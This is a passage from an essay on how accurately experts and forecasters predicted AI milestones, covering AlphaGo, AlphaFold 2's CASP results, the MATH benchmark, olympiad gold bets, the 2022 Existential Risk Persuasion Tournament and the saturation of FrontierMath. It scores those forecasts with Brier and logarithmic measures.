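The idea behind AlphaGo was public for more than a year before the announcement. In December 2014 Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey published a neural network trained on professional games to predict the next move. Without any search, it won 86 per cent of its games against GNU Go, an older, hand-written program, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. *MIT Technology Review* wrote in its headline about the work that neural networks looked set to thrash the best human players.

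Later that month Chris Maddison and colleagues published a larger network and compared its skill to that of a 6-dan player. Two of the colleagues were Silver and Huang, so readers could tell from the author list that DeepMind was working on Go. Players discussing the paper in *Go and AI* were cautious. One objected that the comparison was based on how well the network predicted moves, not on whether it won games. The objection was fair, since one bad move can lose an otherwise good game. But Monte Carlo programs lacked the ability to predict good moves, and it was easy to see how the network might be combined with them.

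Facebook's researchers did combine them during 2015, and their program darkforest rose by two or three dan in a few months to a solid 5 dan. Brundage also cites a meeting of game AI specialists around the start of that year, where people generally agreed that a serious effort by Google or another large company could speed up progress. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014.

The main server for games between programs was closed from 2012 to 2015 (Yamashita, 2020, *CGOS max rating graph*), so a forecaster looking for the jump had to rely on KGS ranks and research papers instead of the server's ratings. Together, these justified moving the 2014 estimate of late 2017 earlier, perhaps by a year. They also made Bowling's limit of five years seem more plausible than Coulom's ten.

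In May 2014 a reader of a blog post about Coulom's forecast asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) for Go. Another reader dismissed the idea, replying that people had surely tried lots of buzzwords. The first reader insisted that it was a specific method, but did not expect it to match the best programs.

On 8 March 2016, the day before the first game against Lee, Brundage made another forecast. DeepMind had measured AlphaGo's strength at two seconds a move. He extrapolated to about five minutes a move, which was closer to match conditions, and got a rating of roughly 3500, about Lee's level. This implied a gain of less than 500 points from 150 times as much thinking time, or fewer than 70 points per doubling. AlphaGo had gained an average of at least 100 points per doubling of hardware. Brundage added that DeepMind had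 been improving the program since October and that Hassabis, who had seen the test results, seemed confident. He concluded that AlphaGo had "a very good chance" of winning.

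## Protein structure: expert expectations and the CASP scores

DeepMind started work on AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein structures, in 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. AlphaFold came first in CASP, the field's blind test, in 2018. A redesigned version, AlphaFold 2, came close to experimental accuracy in the next round, in November 2020. Researchers had published even fewer dated forecasts of this level of accuracy than of AlphaGo's win. They could have extrapolated from CASP scores going back to 1994, but the date they got would have depended heavily on which rounds they used.

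### From a sequence to a shape

The chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed in 1972 that a protein's amino acid sequence fully determines its shape. If he was right, a computer should be able to work out the shape from the sequence, though not by trying every possibility. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) cites a 1969 estimate that a typical protein could take 10³⁰⁰ shapes. Proteins somehow fold without this search, some within milliseconds.

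Dill, Ozkan and colleagues (2007), in *The protein folding problem*, split the subject into three questions: how the forces between atoms favour one shape, how a computer can predict that shape, and how the chain folds into it so quickly. A program can predict the shape without simulating the physical process. For decades the most reliable method was to copy the known structure of a related protein, called a template. This works because related proteins keep much the same shape even after their sequences have become very different.

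A forecast that someone will "solve protein folding" could refer to any of the three questions, but the 2020 result settles only forecasts about predicting a protein's final shape.

### Experts and servers at CASP

In the early 1990s, several groups reported rapid progress in predicting protein structures. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) says that some of these groups may already have known the structures they were predicting. John Moult of the University of Maryland and his colleagues set up CASP to rule this out. It uses only proteins whose structures nobody has yet published, and independent assessors score the predictions without knowing who made them.

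The proteins, called targets, range from those with obvious templates to "free-modelling" targets, which resemble no known structure. Free-modelling targets are the better test of progress because predictors have no template to copy.

CASP takes entries from research groups, which usually have three weeks and can use their own judgement, and from automatic servers, which must reply within 72 hours (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). Comparing their results should show how much the experts add.

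By 2018 human experts seem to have added little. AlQuraishi (2018), in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, says that an automated server from Yang Zhang's group came second to AlphaFold on free-modelling targets. Mohammed AlQuraishi, then at Harvard, had entered a program of his own. If he is correct, a server had overtaken every expert-guided academic group on the hardest proteins. This is slightly uncertain, because elsewhere in the post he credits the Zhang group as a whole.

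In 2020 the servers did about as well as the best entries of any kind had done in 2018, but the best groups again did better. Some of those groups were relying on servers. Lupas and colleagues found that, for one difficult protein, eleven groups had submitted the prediction of a public server run by the Chinese company Tencent, sometimes with small changes. AlphaFold 2 also competed under the three-week rules rather than as a server, so its lead over the servers isn't evidence about the value of human judgement.

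The scores improved unevenly. Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* lists 47 as the best median over all targets in 1994, on the GDT_TS scale, where 100 is a perfect match. After the 1996 round, the *New York Times* headline was "Proteins 1, Computer 0", and one assessor joked that failure could "no longer be guaranteed". The best median reached about 60 in 2002 and stayed there for more than a decade. Crow's *Go with the fold* reports that the organisers were close to abandoning the competition until David Baker's group made unexpected progress in 2014.

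### What researchers predicted before November 2020

In December 1999 IBM announced a five-year, $100 million project to build Blue Gene, a computer 500 times as fast as any then available. Its first job would be to model how proteins fold (Peterson, 1999, *Simplicity makes for superfast computing*), but the announcement gave no date for solving that problem.

Nine months later, in *Can we simulate life's machinery?*, Boyle (2000) interviewed two people who disagreed about the value of more computing, and neither gave a year for solving the folding problem. Scott Le Grand, a molecular biologist turned programmer, thought computers were ready and only the right algorithm was missing. Sorin Istrail, who had led a folding project at Sandia National Laboratories, was "extremely skeptical". He said the field needed to understand the principles of folding, and he wanted 50,000 known structures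 to learn from, when the database held 6,000 or 7,000.

In 2007, a journal asked Dill and colleagues when the folding problem would be solved. They gave no date, but argued that researchers had already solved the central problems of principle and even key problems of practice. For proteins of fewer than about 90 amino acids, web servers could often predict the structure to within 2 to 6 ångströms. They listed large proteins, membrane proteins and errors consistently below 3 ångströms as remaining challenges. Solving these made up most of what AlphaFold 2 achieved thirteen years later, so the claim that the main work was done was far too optimistic. UCSF's *Predicting protein shape* records that in August 2008 *Science* used the headline "Problem Solved* (*sort of)" for an article in which Dill and other protein scientists commented on the field.

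In an article from before AlphaFold appeared, Crow wrote that some researchers thought a solution could come "pretty soon". That was right if it meant a few years, but the phrase is too vague to score.

AlQuraishi's posts are the only well-documented case of a researcher giving a date. Most of the other evidence about expectations comes from after the event. Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate and then president of the Royal Society, said in DeepMind's announcement that the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". None of the statements above put the advance decades away. Moult recalled wondering whether the field would ever get there, but he gave no date.

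One later account has more weight because it describes a commitment made before the result. In Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, from December 2020, a doctoral student writes of having chosen structure prediction as a research topic, expecting it to need several more years of work, and of now thinking a change of topic might be necessary. The original choice shows only that the student did not expect a solution within the length of a doctorate.

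Statements by insiders in the last months before the announcement should not count as forecasts, because the assessors had seen AlphaFold 2's anonymous predictions by August 2020. One of them, Nick Grishin, said the group was either close to solving the problem "or they cheated somehow". Lupas, another assessor, suggested a test using a protein whose structure nobody could have looked up. His laboratory had X-ray data for the protein but had failed to work out its structure for almost a decade. The laboratory solved the structure using AlphaFold 2's prediction as a starting point.

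### AlQuraishi's two forecasts

AlQuraishi studied both biology and computer engineering, and called himself a computational biologist in Software Engineering Daily's *Protein Deep Learning* (2019). He belongs to both groups of forecasters, domain experts and AI practitioners.

In December 2018 he wrote that if the trend including AlphaFold continued, the mean score on free-modelling targets might reach about 85 in two more rounds, or four years. He thought the problem of predicting overall shape could then be called solved. AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 87.0 on these targets in 2020, after two years instead of four, so his forecast has an error of +2 years and a ratio of 2.0.

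He warned that the trend might not continue without new ideas, and that a stricter version of the score, which halves the permitted distances, showed the field much further from a solution. He also thought people at the conference had become too optimistic, because DeepMind's arrival in the field was a one-time event and its engineering might not produce the same gain again. This was a sensible argument, but DeepMind's second entry brought a larger gain than its first.

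The second forecast comes from *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020), in which AlQuraishi recalls that in 2018 he privately expected to wait another ten years, until the late 2020s, for scores above 90 on most targets. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 over all targets, and about two-thirds of its predictions scored above 90. Counting the private forecast as 2028 gives an error of +8 years and a ratio of 5.0, the same as Rémi Coulom's "maybe ten years" for Go. AlQuraishi had no obvious reason to exaggerate his error, but he wrote the forecast down only after he knew the result.

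By 2020 he also remembered the published forecast more loosely, as a median between 70 and 90 rather than "about 85". When others quoted the 2018 post as a successful prediction, he replied that it was not, because he had expected errors of about 4 ångströms by 2022 and AlphaFold 2 had achieved 1.6 in 2020.

Shortly before the conference, he heard that DeepMind was going to declare the problem solved, but this did not fully correct his expectations. He guessed that it meant a median score of about 80, and learned the real figure a few days later.

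### Extending the CASP scores

AlQuraishi published his trend as a graph, but we can roughly reconstruct the scores from his description and CASP's averages. According to CASP, the best free-modelling predictions averaged 52.9 in 2016 and 65.7 in 2018, a gain of 12.8 points. AlQuraishi put AlphaFold's advance at about 1.8 times the average gain per round from 2012 to 2016, which makes that earlier average 12.8/1.8, or about 7.1 points. He also said the gain from 2014 to 2016 was about as large as AlphaFold's. The scores were therefore about 39 in 2012, 40 in 2014, 53 in 2016 and 66 in 2018. These figures are approximate because CASP used the best prediction from any group, while AlQuraishi followed the top-ranked group.

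The table extends this series in four ways.

| Gains used | Starting score | Points per round | Forecast for 2020 | Reaches 85 | Reaches 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | 2016 | 7.1 | 67.1 | 2025 | 2026 |
| 2012–2016 | 2018 | 7.1 | 72.8 | 2023 | 2025 |
| 2012–2018 | 2018 | 9.0 | 74.7 | 2022 | 2023 |
| 2014–2018 | 2018 | 12.8 | 78.5 | 2021 | 2022 |

Adding the single score from 2018 raises the average gain from 7.1 to 9.0 points and moves the date for 85 from 2025 to 2022, which is AlQuraishi's date. Someone who agreed with him that AlphaFold's extra gain might not recur would keep the old rate, start from the new score and get 2023. Someone who thought a new period of faster progress had begun after 2014 would get 2021. (CASP meets only in even years, so the score would actually have appeared in 2022.)

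All four lines were too low for 2020, and the steepest was more than eight points short. AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) gives a different measure of the same progress, with the best score on hard targets at around 40 in 2016 and under 60 in 2018. Repeating that gain gives a little under 80 in 2020, which is slightly closer than the four lines but still well short of 87.

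For hard targets, a score of 85 is probably a better threshold for success than 90. Experimental data for these proteins tend to be poorer, so some of the remaining disagreement may come from errors in the measured structures. Kryshtafovych and colleagues could not tell how much of AlphaFold 2's slightly lower score on hard targets came from errors in its predictions.

Extrapolating from a longer series was no more reliable. The best median score over all targets rose from 47 in 1994 to about 60 in 2002, or 1.6 points a year. A forecaster who extended that line in 2002 would have predicted a score of 90 in 2020 or 2021. That forecast looks accurate in hindsight, but only by luck, because the score stopped rising after 2002. The best median was still near 60 in 2014, and a line drawn from 1994 to 2014 would not have reached 90 until about 2060.

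Chess ratings rose at a fairly steady rate for decades, and Go programs gained about a stone a year. CASP scores rose in bursts, each after a new method, so a straight line through past scores was much weaker evidence of future ones. A fair forecast at the end of 2018 would have put a score of 85 in 2022 or 2023, with perhaps a one in ten chance of reaching it by 2020 and a substantial chance of another long stall.

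### Contacts, databases and a new competitor

The progress after 2014 came largely from a better way of predicting contacts, the pairs of amino acids that lie close together in the folded protein. Suppose a negatively charged amino acid sits next to a positively charged one. If a mutation makes the first one positive, the two repel, and the protein may lose its shape unless another mutation makes the second one negative. A program can therefore predict contacts by comparing many related sequences and looking for positions that change together.

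Starting in the 1990s, researchers tried to predict which amino acids touch in a folded protein by looking for pairs that change together across related proteins. They had little success, partly because two amino acids that don't touch may still change together if both touch a third. From about 2010, new statistical methods separated direct links from indirect ones by analyzing all the pairs at once. Deep learning then made the predictions much more accurate.

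CASP measured precision, the share of predicted contacts that were real. The best group's precision rose from 27 per cent in 2014 to 47 in 2016 and 70 in 2018. Twenty-six methods in 2016 beat the best one from 2014, so the improvement did not depend on one laboratory. A forecaster who saw this had good reason to give more weight to the recent rise in structure scores than to the twelve flat years before it.

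Contact precision failed to predict the next round's progress. It hardly changed between 2018 and 2020, while the best structure predictions for hard targets improved by more than 20 points.

The difference came from how the programs used the sequences. The first AlphaFold used a network trained to estimate the probability of every possible distance between each pair of amino acids. A separate step then adjusted the chain to fit those estimates as closely as possible. AlphaFold 2 used a single network to go from the related sequences to the finished structure. It repeatedly selected which sequences to use, revised its estimate of how the parts of the chain were arranged, and used that estimate to select sequences again. DeepMind trained the whole network on errors in the final structure, so better contact predictions were no longer the only way to improve the results.

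Versions of both ideas were public before DeepMind used them successfully. Jinbo Xu published a method for predicting distances a few weeks before the 2018 results, and some people in the field expected him to win. AlQuraishi thought that Xu's and Zhang's methods together might have rivalled AlphaFold, but the groups worked separately and shared their results mainly at CASP, which is held every two years. AlQuraishi and another team had also built networks that predicted structure directly from sequence. His own did badly at CASP in 2018, so a forecaster would have needed unusual confidence to bet on that approach for 2020.

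The growth of the databases was a weaker guide. Laboratories deposited 2,938 structures in 2000 and 15,436 in 2020, with a roughly linear rise in between, according to an essay on Metaculus. Starting from Istrail's figure of 7,000, the total would have passed his 50,000 in about 2008, in the middle of the long stall. He was right that data would matter, since DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 structures. But nobody could have known in 2000 how many structures would be enough, because the number depended on the method. The database also grew by only about a fifth between 2018 and 2020, too little to explain the large jump in CASP scores.

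Sequences are much cheaper to collect, and about 180 million were available by 2020. The additional sequences helped in 2018, when even contact-based methods unchanged since 2016 got better results. AlphaFold 2 then did well on proteins with few known relatives, so it depended less on related sequences than its predecessors did.

DeepMind's arrival was the hardest signal to interpret. In 2018 its team had about ten researchers, while academic groups had perhaps a few hundred. AlQuraishi attributed about half of the first AlphaFold's improvement to simple new ideas and half to engineering, and expected academic groups to catch up fairly soon. By 2020 they had, with servers matching the best results of 2018, but he had not expected DeepMind to be so far ahead again.

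The servers' scores also allow a rough estimate of when the field would have reached 85 without AlphaFold 2. If it had started from the servers' 2020 level of about 66 and gained seven to nine points a round, it would have reached 85 in 2024 or 2025. The best academic groups were somewhat ahead of the servers, so they might have reached it sooner. By this estimate, DeepMind brought the date forward by around four years. The estimate may be too low, because the other groups were already using ideas from the first AlphaFold.

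Forecasters later made the opposite mistake about DeepMind. In Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021), the 127 forecasters gave a 90 per cent chance that a company owned by Alphabet, DeepMind's parent, would win in 2022. None did, so their forecast had a Brier score of 0.81. The Metaculus essay put the chance at 40 per cent, for a score of 0.16. Its author expected an Alphabet company to win if it entered, but gave only even odds that one would enter.

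### Would more computing power have helped?

A forecast based on computing speed would have had to assume a particular method. In 2000 the obvious one was simulation, in which a computer follows the forces between atoms or tries many possible foldings. Le Grand's program took two to six hours on a home computer for each attempt at a protein of 100 amino acids, and he talked of comparing a million attempts. One computer would have taken between 230 and 680 years to do that for one small protein, so he wanted volunteers to share the work.

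IBM spent five years and $100 million developing Blue Gene, as planned. Dill and colleagues reported that an IBM team had folded a chain of 20 amino acids to within about one ångström of its correct structure, and that a network of volunteers' computers had folded a protein of 36. These were achievements in simulation, but most proteins are several times longer, and the best CASP scores stayed flat during this period.

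Many specialists still thought that physics would be necessary for the fine detail. In 2008 CASP added a category for refining nearly correct models, on the assumption that methods based on known structures would never reach atomic accuracy alone. AlQuraishi says he might have told people the same in 2018. In 2020 none of the refinement methods came close to AlphaFold 2, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that the assumption was probably wrong.

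AlphaFold 2's training took the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics chips for a few weeks. DeepMind had run its largest version of AlphaGo on 280 such chips by early 2016, so a large company could have supplied that much computing power several years earlier. The AlphaFold 2 figure covers only the final training run, not the designs that DeepMind tried and rejected. AlQuraishi thought the ability to test ideas quickly had been essential even to the first AlphaFold. More computing power probably helped DeepMind find the method, but there was no threshold of computing speed that anyone could have used to predict when this would happen.

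### Complexes, motion and folding pathways

Some scientists objected at once to the word "solved". In his December 2020 article *DeepMind and CASP14*, the crystallographer John Helliwell pointed out that about a third of proteins contain metals, whose positions AlphaFold 2 did not predict, and that many proteins move between several shapes as they work. He also thought AlphaFold 2 could not predict the structures of proteins with more than one domain (a section that folds independently). He was too pessimistic about domains, since AlphaFold 2 had scored 93 on a two-domain protein whose domains were both difficult targets.

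Lupas and colleagues objected more broadly that AlphaFold 2 did not predict how a protein folds, finds its partners or changes shape when conditions change, all of which a cell needs it to do. They still considered the prediction problem solved for most single chains. AlQuraishi agreed, but saw two kinds of problem remaining. He regarded predicting complexes of several proteins, and the main alternative shapes of a protein, as engineering problems that might need a great deal of work but no fundamental discovery. He considered the folding process still a scientific problem, which he said might take 5, 10 or 100 years to solve.

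He was soon right about complexes. Progress on them had been small in 2020, but in 2022 CASP's accuracy score for the contact surfaces between proteins almost doubled. Sosnick (2023) attributes this partly to programs that jointly predict how the chains fold and how they join, since proteins often change shape when they meet. Complexes are still not easy to predict, however. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, 2025) describes single-chain prediction as nearly solved since 2020. But many of the single chains in the 2024 round came from complexes, and a program had to model the whole complex well to get them right.

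Predicting how proteins move has proved harder. CASP first tested predictions of several shapes for the same molecule in 2022. CASP's *16th Community Wide Experiment*, which set out plans for the 2024 round, said that the best methods were "still hotly debated". A CASP working group was still meeting on the subject in November 2025, and CASP listed physics-based methods among the topics for discussion. The path a chain takes as it folds also remains an open question, so a forecast about that part of the problem cannot yet be judged.

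## Mathematics: forecasts for competitions and benchmarks

Several groups of forecasters gave probabilities for AI results in mathematics, often years ahead and with written rules for judging the outcome, whereas hardly anyone gave a probability for AlphaFold 2's result before it happened. The mathematics forecasts were about either a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a two-day competition with six problems, or the best score on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing AI models. Because the results are clear, these forecasts can be scored more exactly than most of those for chess, Go or proteins.

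### The MATH benchmark

MATH is a benchmark of contest mathematics problems that are not multiple-choice. In August 2021 the best AI model solved 6.9 per cent of them. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist whose group had released the benchmark, paid the forecasting company Hypermind to collect predictions of the best score at the end of June in each of the next four years. The 60 to 70 forecasters expected 12.7 per cent in 2022, 21 in 2023, 31 in 2024 and 52 in 2025. The 2025 forecast surprised Steinhardt, who had thought the problems would stay hard for longer.

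The best score at the end of June 2022 was already 50.3 per cent. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) attributes the jump to Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. The forecasters had expected that level in mid-2025, so their error was +3 years after a lead time of ten months, a ratio of about 4.3. Google published Minerva on the day the 2022 forecast was due to settle. If Google had published it a day later, the best score would have been about 7 per cent, below the forecast of 12.7 per cent.

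Hypermind's forecasters had weak incentives, averaging about $20 per question, and the website limited how much uncertainty they could express. Forecasts made under better conditions were not much more accurate. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, whose members could enter any probability distribution. The group gave only about a one in four chance that the best score in 2026 would be above 50 per cent.

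Forecasts made just after Minerva were better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published a forecast for June 2023, and the actual result, 69.6 per cent, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution. He had listed possible improvements and thought they could easily add 14 points. Afterwards he compared the list with how OpenAI had set the new record. By his earlier reasoning, a larger and better-trained model should have added about six points. He credited about eight more to training the model on its own step-by-step solutions, keeping only those that reached the right answer. He had forgotten that newer models would also learn from more data, and that the next record-holder might use less specialised mathematical text than Minerva. These omissions biased his estimate in opposite directions, so they had little effect on the total.

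The rules for settling the forecast made a 15-point difference. That summer GPT-4 scored 84.3 per cent with a tool for running code, but the rules excluded calculators, because a short program can solve many contest problems by trying every possible answer. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) asked Metaculus forecasters to predict the best score by 2025, which turned out to be 94.8 per cent. Their final estimate was 95, but they could revise it until the last day.

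### Bets on olympiad gold

In November 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, were looking for a near-term event that their general disagreements about AI would lead them to predict differently. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave AI less than an 8 per cent chance of being able to win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky said more than 16 per cent, which Christiano treated as 16.

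Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility, measured in bits, on whether a machine would reach gold at the olympiad. Yudkowsky's probability was 16 per cent and Christiano's was 8. If a machine reached gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8), or one bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. Each amount is the difference between their logarithmic scores, in base 2 instead of base *e*. Christiano added that neither of them had thought carefully about the olympiad, so readers could reasonably ignore the result.

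Christiano had raised his estimate considerably after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. Four correct solutions out of six are sometimes enough for gold, and some problems that are hard for students are easy for a program that can work through long algebra. With four contests to try, a machine might find one whose problems happened to suit it. One commenter, who had served on the jury of a harder competition, pointed to 2015, when a specialised program might have solved five of the problems but could not have attempted the sixth. Christiano was more confident that a machine would fail on the hardest problem in each contest, and gave it less than a 4 per cent chance of solving one.

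Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, thought gold was much more likely. Early on, one trader pushed the price down from 58 to 40 per cent and thought this was a very good bet. The price had reached 69 per cent by July 2024, when Google DeepMind announced that its AI had reached silver-medal standard, and it jumped to 93 per cent after OpenAI's announcement a year later. The early prices are weak evidence of what people believed, because traders were using play money and would wait several years for the payout, but even 40 per cent was a better forecast than Christiano's or Yudkowsky's.

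In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he would concede if someone credibly and publicly announced that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had fully solved enough of that year's problems for gold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results within about a week of that date, so Yudkowsky won on those terms.

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus question about MATH, joined Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, in betting on slow progress. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists the advances they were betting against. They would lose if more than one happened by the end of 2025. The advances included a robot that washes dishes about as fast as a person, a nearly faultless self-driving car, a score above 90 per cent on MATH and an olympiad gold medal.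 The last two were enough to lose the bet, provided the 2025 olympiad results met its detailed terms.

### The 2022 tournament

The most systematic forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters, about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

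According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers recruited the other half, whom they called "domain experts", from fields relevant to existential risk. Most were therefore not mathematicians. On questions about AI and mathematics, the specialists among them were AI practitioners.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave the 2025 olympiad result a probability of 2.3 per cent and the tournament's experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Their Brier scores are (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84, and their logarithmic scores are −ln 0.023 = 3.77 and −ln 0.086 = 2.45. Lower scores are better. The next table adds the forecasts from the bet. Christiano's scores there are the lowest he could have got, since he said "less than 8 per cent".

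| Made | Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Early Manifold price | 40% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 2022 | Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 1.83 |
| 2022 | Tournament experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 |
| 2022 | Christiano | Under 8% | 0.85 | 2.53 |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 |
| – | Coin toss | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Everyone did worse than a forecast of 50 per cent would have done, but one event is not enough to show that all these forecasts were unreasonable. If the experts were perfectly calibrated, about one in twelve of the events they gave an 8.6 per cent chance would still happen. For events the superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, the rate would be about one in 43.

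Bad luck is a less likely explanation given the tournament's three benchmark questions, which covered MATH, MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts).

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Tournament experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

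The experts gave each of the four outcomes a probability two to four times as high as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that treats the outcomes as independent. All four depended on language models improving quickly, so they are closer to one test than to four.

Some of the superforecasters' error on MATH came from not knowing the latest result. Their forecasts in the tournament's first stage typically date from July 2022. Steinhardt reports that their 95th percentile for the 2024 score at that stage was 55 per cent, although Minerva had just scored 50 per cent. The superforecasters later raised their estimates, but they still expected a lower score than the experts, whose median for 2024 was 80 per cent.

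### Why simple trends won overall

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had settled, and superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them overall. The experts' advantage on AI questions did not extend to other subjects. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected nearly twice as much carbon dioxide to be captured from the air as superforecasters did, and both forecasts were far too high. Because the experts expected faster progress in both AI and green technology, their better AI scores may be partly due to optimism about technology, as well as to knowledge.

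Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. Members of the public did much worse than the forecasters.

This does not show that trend lines predicted AI well, because many of the 38 questions asked about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen, such as those involving nuclear or biological weapons. Predicting little change is hard to beat on such questions, and good scores on them can hide bad scores on AI questions. For the olympiad, a forecast of no change would have given gold a probability near zero and received a very bad logarithmic score.

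The trend in MATH scores changed sharply during the tournament. Scores had barely risen before Minerva, but a straight line from 6.9 per cent in August 2021 to 50.3 per cent in June 2022 would have passed 100 per cent in mid-2023, when the actual score was 69.6 per cent. Anyone extrapolating from the scores in 2022 first had to decide whether Minerva was a one-time jump or the new rate of progress. AlQuraishi faced the same decision after the first AlphaFold.

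After Minerva, forecasters on Metaculus also brought forward their estimates for *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), an olympiad question that opened in March 2021. In mid-2022 they moved their estimate from about ten years away to about seven, or roughly from 2032 to 2029. By February 2025 the median was April 2026, with half the probability between early 2025 and March 2028. These are not forecasts of the gold-level results that OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved in July 2025, because the question requires the winning AI to be open-source, which is a harder condition. In October 2025 the question was still open and the forecast was August 2026.

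Still, the estimate had moved about six years closer in less than three years. A good estimate should not keep moving in the same direction, because forecasters who see that pattern can allow for the next move. These forecasters seem to have waited for each new result and then adjusted too little.

### How long FrontierMath was supposed to last

By late 2024 the best models scored above 90 per cent on MATH, which left little room to tell them apart. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a much harder benchmark from Epoch AI, with hundreds of unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians. A specialist typically needs hours or days to solve one. Each answer is a definite object, such as a large whole number or a formula, so a computer can check it and a guess has less than a 1 per cent chance of being right. None of the six models Epoch tested solved more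 than 2 per cent of the problems.

Epoch had shown some of the hardest problems to Fields Medal winners. Terence Tao called them "extremely challenging". He thought that, in the near term, solving them without an expert in the right area would take something like a graduate student in a related field working with AI and algebra software. The news site AI World quotes him as predicting that the problems would "resist AIs for several years". Timothy Gowers had no idea how to solve the ones he looked at and said they were at "a different level of difficulty from IMO problems". Igor Pak, a mathematician at UCLA, thought that AI would solve some problems within five or ten years and might not solve others for 50.

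In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems mostly written by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each contributor did a short research project, often lasting weeks, and turned the result into one problem with a checkable answer. Epoch wrote on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026). QbitAI reports a best score at launch of about 5 per cent, while AI World reports 6.3 per cent, which corresponds to three of the 48 problems that Epoch kept private.

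Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent. The model also solved the only Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

Few of the 2024 and 2025 remarks were literally false. A prediction that a problem will be solved "within five or ten" years is correct if it is solved after one, and a statement that something might take 50 years cannot be proved wrong. Tao's "several years" is easier to check, although it is not an exact length of time and he had seen only the first release, not Tier 4. A model solved nearly all of the harder Tier 4 problems 22 months after the first release. None of these remarks would have led a listener to expect that, and anyone who planned around them would have been years late.

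The mathematicians were probably right about how hard the problems are for people, but a problem that needs rare knowledge can still be easy for a model that has read the relevant papers, and some problems may have shortcuts. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last unsolved problem, told QbitAI's readers that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that in contests with numerical answers, someone who has seen enough similar problems usually recognises the main idea at once and the difficulty lies in the calculation, whereas writing a proof takes different skills.

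### Scores near zero

The percentage of problems solved is a poor measure of progress when it is close to 0 or 100. Suppose a model's chance of solving a problem depends on the gap between its ability and the problem's difficulty, as an expected chess score depends on a gap in ratings. If the model's ability rises steadily, its percentage rises slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. The log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share solved, correct for this if the problems are about equally hard. Going from 2 to 4 per cent adds 0.71 to the log-odds, almost nine times the 0.08 added by going from 50 to 52 per cent.

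In log-odds, the Hypermind forecasts for MATH follow close to a straight line, rising by about 0.7 a year. In percentages, the same path runs from 6.9 in 2021 to 52 in 2025 and seems to accelerate, which is how Steinhardt described it. The best score rose by an average of 1.6 a year in log-odds between August 2021 and the end of 2024. The forecasters had chosen a sensible shape for the curve, but their rate was less than half the true one.

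When every model scores close to zero, the scores cannot show which is closest to succeeding. A model that solves none of 50 problems may still have a true success rate of up to about 6 per cent. The first FrontierMath results were all under 2 per cent, and Scientific American took them as a sign that ordinary language models lacked the ability to reason. But one of the six models was o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in long chains of reasoning. It looked no better than the others because nearly all the problems were too hard for any of them. Within about six weeks, its successor, o3, raised the best reported score to 24 per cent.

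A forecaster in November 2024 also could not have extrapolated from model size, because the scores were all below 2 per cent and showed no trend to extend to larger models. Size had explained only part of the earlier gains on MATH, about six of the nineteen points by Steinhardt's reasoning.

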